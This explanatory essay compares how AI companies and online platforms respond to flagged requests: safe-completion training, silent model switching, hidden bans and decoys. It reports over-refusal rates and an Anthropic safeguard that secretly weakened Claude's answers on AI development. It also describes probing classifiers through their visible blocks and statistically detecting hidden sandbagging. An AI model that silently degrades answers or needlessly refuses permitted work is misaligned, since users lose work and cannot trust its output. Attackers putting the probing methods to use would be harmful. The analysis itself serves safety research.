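More accurate classifiers can't help much when an honest request and a criminal one are identical, so Anthropic offers two verification programs whose members get safeguards that allow more of their work. The Cyber Verification Program is for people with a legitimate defensive purpose, and the Life Sciences Verification Program is for organizations that do biological research.

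Membership of the cybersecurity programme doesn't remove every restriction. When Anthropic wrote its help page, the programme covered Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not Opus 5.5, so a security team might have to choose between the newest model and an older one that restricts its work less.

Daybreak Blue is a level of OpenAI's programme for security professionals. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval covers only a particular person or service, organization, project, model and product. This limits what a thief could do with a stolen account, but an approved company has to apply again for access on another project.

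OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Daybreak Blue raised the completion rate for finding, analysing and patching software flaws to 100% in the company's tests of GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Verification doesn't help users who have just received a cancer diagnosis and want to understand it, because they have no professional purpose to prove. They still depend on an accurate classifier and a useful fallback.

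### Partial answers at OpenAI

OpenAI has tried to make plain refusals less common. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train models to judge the safety of their answer rather than the user's apparent intent. In the paper's example, OpenAI's earlier o3 model fully answered a technical question about fireworks but refused a blunter request for the same information.

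With the new method, the model learns to choose among three responses. It answers harmless questions fully. If a full answer would be risky, it gives a soft refusal, which offers general information without practical details. If even general information would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why, and suggests an alternative.

During training, a grader scores each answer for helpfulness and safety, both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is

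reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars. Detailed instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview with advice on protecting a car might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model learns to give the overview. These scores are invented, but OpenAI's policy permits broad descriptions of well-known car theft methods.

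The helpfulness score also gives credit for clear refusals and useful alternatives, so a model can earn a reasonable reward even when it has to withhold everything the user asked for.

The researchers trained two nearly identical models, one to refuse and the other to give safe partial answers, and compared them. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained with the new method. They used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic and had an AI model grade four answers to each prompt.

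In the controlled comparison, partial answers improved safety on questions with both harmless and harmful uses. They also raised the helpfulness of safe responses to malicious requests by more than one point on a four-point scale. Safety on harmless and malicious questions stayed about the same overall, although it fell slightly on malicious requests for help with crime.

GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use questions and 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two products differ in many other ways, so the training method can't explain the whole difference. On the same prompts, the two nearly identical models were about equally safe, but the one that gave partial answers was more helpful by about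 half a point.

Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated grader. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy:

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | More helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical models | 90% with partial answers, 87% with refusals | 53% with partial answers, 30% with refusals |
| Released models | 90% for GPT-5 Thinking, 85% for o3 | 56% for GPT-5 Thinking, 32% for o3 |

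The reviewers called the remaining comparisons of helpfulness a tie.

OpenAI still uses the approach. In its biology tests, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it needlessly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, twice the earlier model's 1.1%. The gain in safe responses was much larger than the rise in needless refusals in these tests, but on a service where harmless questions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, one extra refusal per hundred harmless questions could affect a lot of people.

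Astra also refuses more attempts to misuse it for hacking. OpenAI reports that it refused 91.5% of one set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Astra still complied with the other 8.5% and might be too cautious with legitimate security work.

OpenAI's partial answers come from the strongest model but leave out some detail, while a user whose request Claude switches to a weaker model may get a complete answer from a model that makes more mistakes. Partial answers may also be harder for the company to count, because an OpenAI model can withhold details itself, and the request counts as flagged only if a separate classifier also acts. Claude switches models only after Anthropic's classifier fires, so every switch leaves a record of a flag.

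### Delays and weaker models at OpenAI

OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and has switched users to weaker models. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, handled suspected hacking in April 2026. Codex sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2 and displayed a notice. After repeated flags, it could send all of an account's requests to that model until the user was verified or the restriction ended. Vaughan also cites dozens of reports from developers whose legitimate work triggered the classifier.

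OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.6 describes a different procedure. The system holds a risky request for an additional check and tells the user that this may take longer. If the original model's answer passes, the user receives it. While waiting, the user may be able to choose GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but weaker model that doesn't use this check. OpenAI says the check won't switch models without telling the user.

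An honest user who can wait therefore doesn't have to accept a worse answer. But many risky requests from one account can trigger the check for everything it sends to the two stronger versions of GPT-5.6, including questions unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. The extra checks end only after a period with fewer risky requests, and new flags can extend them.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI advises honest users to rewrite a blocked request. It suggests asking for a narrower, defensive result and leaving out unnecessary details. It also warns that new wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed.

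OpenAI responds differently to business customers of its cybersecurity models. If suspicious activity passes an unpublished threshold, the company can temporarily withdraw access. Customers whose data OpenAI doesn't store may also receive an error on an individual suspicious request, probably because the company can't examine their conversations later and has to act while the request is in progress.

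In a description of its cyber resilience work, OpenAI says it may block an answer, send a request to a safer or less capable model, or refer the account for enforcement. A guide to one product therefore may not apply to another, and it can quickly go out of date.

### Whether partial answers reveal more than refusals

Partial answers can, in principle, reveal more about a system's safety threshold, because a third possible response raises the maximum information that each response can carry. Partial answers also vary in detail, which raises the maximum further. But much of that variation may reflect the model's choice of words rather than its safety limits, so the maximum is a poor guide to how much an attacker learns in practice.

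Plain refusals also give attackers information about the threshold. The AI Security Institute's automated search succeeded using only whether each request was blocked, though on accounts exempt from bans. Partial answers could also reduce retries from honest users, who may already have what they need. This would make persistent attackers easier to notice, but OpenAI's study didn't measure how often people tried again.

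Yuan and colleagues tested safety and helpfulness, but not what the partial answers revealed about the boundary. Anthropic's documentation also includes no measurement of what its visible switch reveals. From these sources, the effect could be large or negligible.

The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of Astra against automated attackers that read each answer and adjusted their next attempt. A model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models, but the models differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of partial answers. The tests also left out the classifiers that protect the public service.

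A better experiment would use the two nearly identical models that Yuan and colleagues trained, and compare how many attempts the same attackers need against each. Researchers could then repeat the test with account limits, since a more revealing answer may be of little use to an attacker who gets only a few tries.

Even if partial answers reveal nothing about the boundary, someone could assemble harmful knowledge from many of them. OpenAI expects people seeking biological or chemical weapons to ask persistently for information that also has legitimate uses. It worries less about a single unsafe answer, because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated help tailored to each step. Yuan and colleagues graded each answer separately, so their results don't measure this risk.

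## Hidden, delayed and decoy responses, and Claude's hidden safeguard

A visible fallback shows an attacker that a classifier has acted. Some operators therefore respond in secret, so that attackers they have caught carry on unaware. The third version of reCAPTCHA does this in a small way by hiding its score from visitors. Facebook, several game companies and the internet company Cloudflare have gone further, as Anthropic briefly did with paying customers in June 2026.

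### Why Facebook hid its response

Three Facebook engineers set out the reasoning in 2011. Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, describe software that ran 25 billion checks a day on users' actions, looking for phishing, spam and fake accounts. They divide an attack into four phases:

1. **Attack.** Nobody has noticed the attacker yet.
2. **Detect.** Facebook has noticed the attack but is still preparing a response, for example by training a classifier.
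3. **Defence.** The response works, and the attacker has not yet realized it.
4. **Mutate.** The attacker has realized it and is looking for a way around.

The cycle then starts again. Attackers do their damage in the first two phases, so Facebook tried to shorten those phases and lengthen the other two. It lengthened the mutate phase by relying on features that are hard to change. A phisher can reword a message in seconds, but sending it from new internet addresses may take a network of hijacked computers. Facebook lengthened the defence phase by hiding its response. Suspected phishers could still see the phishing messages they had sent, but the intended victims could not.

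The benefit is easy to express as a fraction:

share of time the attack works = (attack + detect) / (attack + detect + defence + mutate)

Suppose the first two phases last ten hours together, the attacker notices a visible block after one hour, and finding a way around it takes another nine. The attack then works for ten of every 20 hours, or half the time. If hiding the response means the attacker takes 21 hours to notice the block instead of one, the attack works for ten of every 40 hours, or a quarter of the time, even though Facebook is no better at detecting it.

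Stein and colleagues don't say how much time concealment gained in practice. Facebook could measure such effects by withholding a response from a small group of flagged users and comparing them with the rest, and the engineers describe using this method to evaluate classifiers. They also mention "subverting attack canaries", presumably test messages that attackers send to themselves to check whether their messages still arrive. An attacker who can make that check learns about the block almost as quickly as if Facebook had announced it.

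Facebook was willing to accept a higher false positive rate in order to respond sooner. Its engineers preferred a 2% rate today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when the same attack would affect 100,000. Acting today would wrongly flag about 20 people instead of about 1,000. But if the response is hidden, those 20 could keep writing to friends without finding out that nobody is receiving their messages. A visible block would at least prompt them to complain or call their friends instead.

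### Delayed bans in online games

Some developers sell programs for cheating in online games, which aim a player's weapon or show where opponents are hiding. When a game company bans their customers, the developers want to know how the company detected the program. Suppose a developer releases a new version every day. If a ban comes within an hour of a release, the developer knows which version failed, but if it comes two weeks later, any of 14 versions could be responsible.

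Riot Games' */dev* (2018), a post by the staff who remove cheaters from the game League of Legends, explains that they often stay silent to hide their detection methods. A 2024 */dev* post by another Riot developer, mirageofpenguins, reports that cheaters had typically played more than 45 games before Riot banned them. After Riot introduced its new anti-cheat software, Vanguard, that fell to fewer than ten, and the remaining delay was "mostly deliberate". Riot wanted cheat developers to take longer to realize that it had detected their product, because each update they release can require a new detection method.

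This secrecy harms other players. A standard League of Legends match has ten players, so a cheater who plays ten more games can spoil them for up to 90 opponents and teammates, and one who plays 45 more can spoil them for up to 405.

About three months after the change, Riot reported that it had banned more than 175,000 accounts and that only about one ranked game in 200 included someone using this kind of cheat. The rate had fallen below 1% for the first time in nearly four years. Riot's own figures describe the whole anti-cheat system, and can't show that delaying bans helps, because Vanguard also stops many cheats from running at all and the delay before a ban became shorter as cheating fell. To test whether delays help, Riot would have to ban the users of some cheats immediately and the users of others later, then compare how soon each cheat came back in a new form.

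Riot also reported that fewer than one ban in 10,000 was a false positive, which would be fewer than 18 of the 175,000. That figure leaves out bans on stolen accounts and on people who had bought second-hand hardware from a banned cheater, and it includes only the mistakes that Riot found and reversed.

Valve, which runs the game platform Steam, tells players that they are banned but not which program triggered the ban. According to its help page *I've been VAC banned*, sharing this "would only benefit cheat developers." Players can't appeal, although Valve lifts bans that it finds to be wrong. An innocent player therefore can't point out that the suspicious program was, say, a harmless tool for recording video. But they know they have lost access, unlike the Facebook user with undelivered messages.

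### Decoys that only cheaters can see

Activision, which publishes Call of Duty, sometimes lets detected cheaters keep playing so that it can study them. Its *Call of Duty Warzone Ricochet Anti-Cheat Season Two Update* (2022) explains that data from these cheaters helps the company ban accounts in more effective waves. Meanwhile, Activision weakens the cheaters to protect other players. Its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023) describes making honest players invisible to a cheater, or taking away the cheater's weapons, which the cheater will probably notice very quickly.

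One of these measures is a decoy player that Activision calls a hallucination. It copies the movements of a real person in the match, and cheating software treats it as real, but honest players can't see it. Normally the game company has to recognize cheating, and cheat developers change their programs' behaviour to avoid detection. *Reversing Anti-Cheat's Detection-Generation Cycle With Configurable Hallucinations* (Durst and Taylor, 2023) explains that decoys swap these roles, so the developers have to recognize the fakes and the company can change how the fakes behave.

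Activision can also place near a suspect a decoy player that only cheating software can detect. If the suspect aims at the decoy, the company has strong evidence of cheating. An honest player can't react to something invisible, so in principle the test should produce very few false positives. A score threshold, by contrast, always catches some honest people whose behaviour looks unusual.

Other hidden measures have side effects. Activision withdrew one that slowed cheaters down and scrambled their controls, because honest players found the slow-moving opponents distracting.

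Activision offers little evidence that secrecy reduces cheating. It says it acted against four cheaters for every one that players reported, but that ratio measures how well it detects cheaters, not whether hiding the response helped. Its clearest result came from a public announcement in 2023 that it could detect devices that give players an unfair advantage, and that it would warn and penalize their users. Use of the devices dropped 59% within two weeks. Of the players involved, 57% didn't use them again, while 43% tried to get around the rule. Visible enforcement seems to have deterred many casual cheaters and prompted the determined ones to adapt, as Facebook's engineers would have predicted.

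Secrecy is also the exception at Activision. Its *Call of Duty Ricochet Anti-Cheat Modern Warfare III Progress Report* (2023) says that it often removes cheaters from a match immediately and only sometimes lets them keep playing to gather information.

### Cloudflare's maze for web crawlers

Crawlers are programs that copy web pages in bulk, and AI companies use them to collect training data. A website can ask crawlers to stay away, but some ignore the request. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) announced a tool that leads such crawlers into a set of linked pages written by AI. Once a website owner turns the tool on, Cloudflare automatically adds these decoy pages when it detects a misbehaving crawler.

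Cloudflare's reason for not simply blocking the crawlers is the same as Facebook's. The Decoder's *Cloudflare unveils AI maze to trap unwanted web crawlers* quotes the company explaining that a block can alert attackers, who then change their approach. Decoys also waste the crawler's resources. If three of every four pages a crawler collects are decoys, it has to request four times as many pages to get the same amount of real material.

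The maze can also identify crawlers. *Cloudflare builds an AI to lead AI scraper bots* (The Register, 2025) quotes Cloudflare's argument that "no real human would go four links deep" into such pages. The company adds visitors who go that deep to its list of known bots. Like Activision's decoy players, the pages are both a response to suspicion and a test of whether it is right.

Cloudflare is describing how its product should work, not reporting how much it slows crawlers down. The company also planned to make the decoy links harder to spot, so it evidently expected crawler developers to learn to avoid them, and decoys may only delay an arms race rather than prevent it.

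If Cloudflare misjudged a crawler from a library that archives websites, the library could store invented pages as a record of the real site. The mistake could go unnoticed for years, whereas a librarian would soon notice an error message.

### The safeguard that Anthropic hid

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it promised to inform users whenever its safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation passed a request to a weaker model. It described a further safeguard only on page 13 of the 319-page system card, which covers the model's abilities and risks. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the launch, reproduces the original passage.

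The fourth safeguard applied to requests for help with "frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced language models. Anthropic gave three examples: preparing the main stage of a model's training, running training across many computers, and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less capably, and Anthropic would not tell the user. The company named three possible methods:

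- **Prompt modification.** Software changes the instructions that reach the model along with the user's request.
- **Steering vectors.** Software adds numbers to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning.** Engineers retrain a small set of the numbers that determine how the model behaves, which gives them a modified version without the cost of retraining the whole model.

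Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The share of requests affected within those organizations could be much higher. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would weaken 30% of the answers they received. If they sent 1% of traffic, it would weaken 3%.

Anthropic first said it imposed the restriction because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but that ban does little to stop the people most willing to break it. Anthropic later also cited national security. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company did not want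 Claude to help foreign adversaries optimize their chips.

The safeguard was hard to build without damaging the model more broadly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised after the controversy, reports that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. Anthropic also saw apparent distress, which it tracks in case its models have experiences that matter morally. It found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched.

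### What the critics objected to

Researchers objected within hours. Many relied on Claude to write code for their experiments and could no longer tell whether a poor answer was an ordinary mistake or the result of a deliberate limit. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Anthropic had described making the model less effective, not making it insert errors, but the difference may not matter much to someone running an experiment. If a researcher is comparing two training methods and Claude writes weaker code for one, the results will favour the other, and the researcher may unknowingly publish a false result.

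Many safety researchers feared that the safeguard would misjudge them. Their research often involves training models and studying how they work, which can look very much like building a more powerful model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes conversations with many of its author's friends in safety research. Almost none could work out whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, so they were very reluctant to use Fable 5. Anthropic was already losing some users it had not intended to restrict, even though the restriction was meant for a tiny share of traffic.

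The secrecy also damaged trust in answers that the safeguard hadn't affected. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned", meaning that its behaviour doesn't serve the person using it.

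Other critics saw a commercial motive. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch, and the restriction weakened the help its competitors could get. Goldman (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Ball said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for this work. He argued that if the aim was to slow progress at the frontier, the leading company should have restricted only itself.

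The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was more sympathetic on this point, arguing in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that Anthropic may legitimately stop customers from using its product to build competitors, whether for commercial reasons, safety reasons or both. But secrecy made the motives harder to judge, because users who can't see which requests the safeguard affects can't check whether it targets dangerous work or simply useful work by rivals.

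Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, one day after the launch. Requests that triggered the safeguard would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, like those in the other areas, but the restriction itself remained. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

### Could attackers have probed a visible safeguard?

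*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. The company wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. It reasoned that a visible safeguard takes time to build because attackers can probe it, so it has to be robust, and that a hidden one could have a narrower target, be ready sooner and cause very few false positives. Anthropic concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

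The claim about probing is well supported. The AI Security Institute's automated search got past Anthropic's classifiers using only information on whether each request had been blocked. In experiments with image classifiers, Feng and colleagues also beat the Blacklight defence by using its visible rejections as feedback.

A hidden safeguard may still give attackers some information, but the essay on silent safeguards argues that it would give them very little. An automated search has to score each attempt to improve the next one, and an answer that is slightly worse than usual is much harder to score than a block. The argument is plausible, but the essay doesn't support it with an experiment. A test would have to run the same search against visible and hidden versions of one safeguard and count how often it reached genuinely useful answers.

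Earlier work on images suggests why such a test is necessary. Li and colleagues decided against having Blacklight return misleading answers, partly because any that happened to be correct would still help an attacker. A language model that is only slightly less capable than usual still gives many correct answers.

Anthropic used visible fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology, where a successful attack could do more immediate harm. A footnote in the essay calls this odd if hidden safeguards are so much harder to beat. One possible reason is the risk to honest users in those fields. If Fable 5 secretly held back while checking a hospital's software, the hospital might conclude that the software had no serious flaws and start using it.

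The need for more time is a less convincing reason. Anthropic announced the switch to a visible safeguard a day after the launch and promised to begin it that week. Lambert had already asked why the company didn't use a classifier to pass AI research requests to a weaker model, as it did elsewhere. Anthropic could evidently have had a visible version almost at once if it accepted more mistakes.

### Did secrecy allow a narrower target?

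Anthropic's claim about false positives makes sense because a company needs a smaller safety margin if attackers can't see where the boundary is. Mowshowitz agrees, noting that a visible switch lets anyone find out what triggers the classifier, so the company has to block much more.

Later events fit the claim. After the change, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives. The revised system card drops the 0.03% estimate and describes the new classifiers as aimed narrowly at frontier development. It adds that Anthropic prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner. But the company published no comparison of the two versions, so the size of the difference is unknown.

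The 0.03% was also an estimate of all the traffic that the safeguard would affect, not of its mistakes. It would have weakened the answers to about 300 of every million requests. That total would be the same whether nearly all 300 came from people building rival models, which would make the safeguard very precise, or half came from students and safety researchers, which would make half of its interventions mistakes.

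Users would normally help to settle this by complaining. When a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" on 10 June, the question triggered a visible switch to the weaker model. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. It isn't clear that complaints caused the correction, but users can report an error they can see. With a hidden safeguard, Anthropic would have had to find every mistake by itself, and would have felt less pressure to do so. The safeguard could also have grown broader over time without customers knowing why their results had become worse.

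A low false positive rate may therefore be hard to maintain in secret, even if the safeguard starts out narrow. The rate also doesn't capture all of the harm. Mowshowitz compares a hidden change to 0.03% of requests with a visible switch on 0.3%. He prefers the visible switch, because the hidden change could make people suspicious of perhaps 3% of requests, 100 times as many as it affected. The 3% is only an illustration, but safety researchers did avoid Fable 5, so the effect was real. With a visible switch, users also know that their answer came from Opus 4.8.

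### When users can check the answer

A hidden safeguard stays secret only as long as attackers can't tell a weakened answer from a good one. Two commenters on the essay disagreed about how hard this would be. One expected well-funded groups in China to learn the pattern in only a few hours and then treat a weakened answer like a refusal. The other doubted this, because someone who had never seen Fable 5's best work on AI research would have nothing to compare a weakened answer with.

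A third reader's experience supports the doubter. The app visibly moved them to Opus 4.8 while they were checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The answers were so good that they would not have noticed the switch without the label.

Someone can learn little about a hidden safeguard from one answer, but can learn more by comparing many. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of practical programming, Fable 5 solves 80% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solves 69.2%. Suppose a hidden safeguard lowered a model's success rate by the same amount. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, someone would need results from about 250 tasks with the safeguard and 250 without it. If the safeguard lowered the success rate from 80% to 40%, about 20 of each would be enough.

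A mild reduction in the model's help is hard to notice but leaves an attacker with most of that help, while a severe reduction gives more protection but is easier to detect. Hiding the reduction also favours large attackers over honest individuals. A company secretly building a rival model has staff, other AI models and thousands of results to compare, while a doctoral student may have one failed experiment and no way to find out why it failed.

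Hidden safeguards are also easier to detect in some subjects than in others. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon can't easily check an answer, but programmers can run the code, time it, and see whether the model they are training improves. Skilled attackers are therefore unusually able to detect the safeguard Anthropic hid, although small flaws in a long training run could still take weeks to find.

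Anthropic weakened the safeguard further by announcing it. Although the company hid each use, anyone planning to build a rival model knew to be suspicious. Keeping the safeguard secret would have protected it better, but customers would then have been paying for a service whose limits the company had deliberately concealed.

### Why cheats and customers differ

Game companies and Cloudflare also deceive people, or at least their software, but have faced no comparable backlash. The main difference is what the deceived people were entitled to expect. A cheater who shoots at an imaginary opponent loses an advantage that the rules forbid. Someone whose crawler ignores a website's instructions has little ground to complain about the quality of the pages it collects. A person who pays for Claude and asks a permitted question expects the model to try, and may use the answer in a product, a paper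 or a decision about someone's health.

The amount of evidence also differs. Activision says that it weakens accounts it has verified as cheating, and that player reports alone can't trigger this. It also places decoys near players it merely suspects, but honest players can't see the decoys and lose nothing. Anthropic's safeguard acted on the apparent subject of a request, which doesn't show whether someone is building a competing product or studying how to make AI systems safer.

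Facebook's hidden messages are a harder case. Phishing can spread through thousands of accounts in hours, so delaying the attacker's discovery protects many innocent people. But an innocent sender relies on messages arriving, just as a researcher relies on Claude's answers. The secrecy is easier to defend if it is brief and Facebook soon checks whether the account's owner sent the messages. Facebook's policy of returning hijacked accounts to their owners at least gives some innocent senders a way to find out that messages were hidden.

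Mowshowitz partly defends hidden limits on AI models, arguing that users have never had full transparency because every AI company trains its models to avoid some kinds of answer, often in ways users can't see. This is true, but this training changes the model for everyone, so researchers can test it, publish their findings, and expect others to get similar results. Anthropic's safeguard would have given two people with similar questions different versions of the model, depending on a hidden judgement about each request.

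Anthropic could also have relied on batch-level monitoring and later restricted or banned the accounts responsible, without weakening any answers. Mowshowitz likewise suggests banning accounts or limiting access to approved users. An attacker learns little from a delayed ban, as in League of Legends, and an honest customer can rely on every answer in the meantime. But a rival developer would get the model's full help until the ban. Anthropic said publicly that its main concern was foreign adversaries. Mowshowitz notes that account bans are almost useless against them, because a well-funded group can open new accounts.
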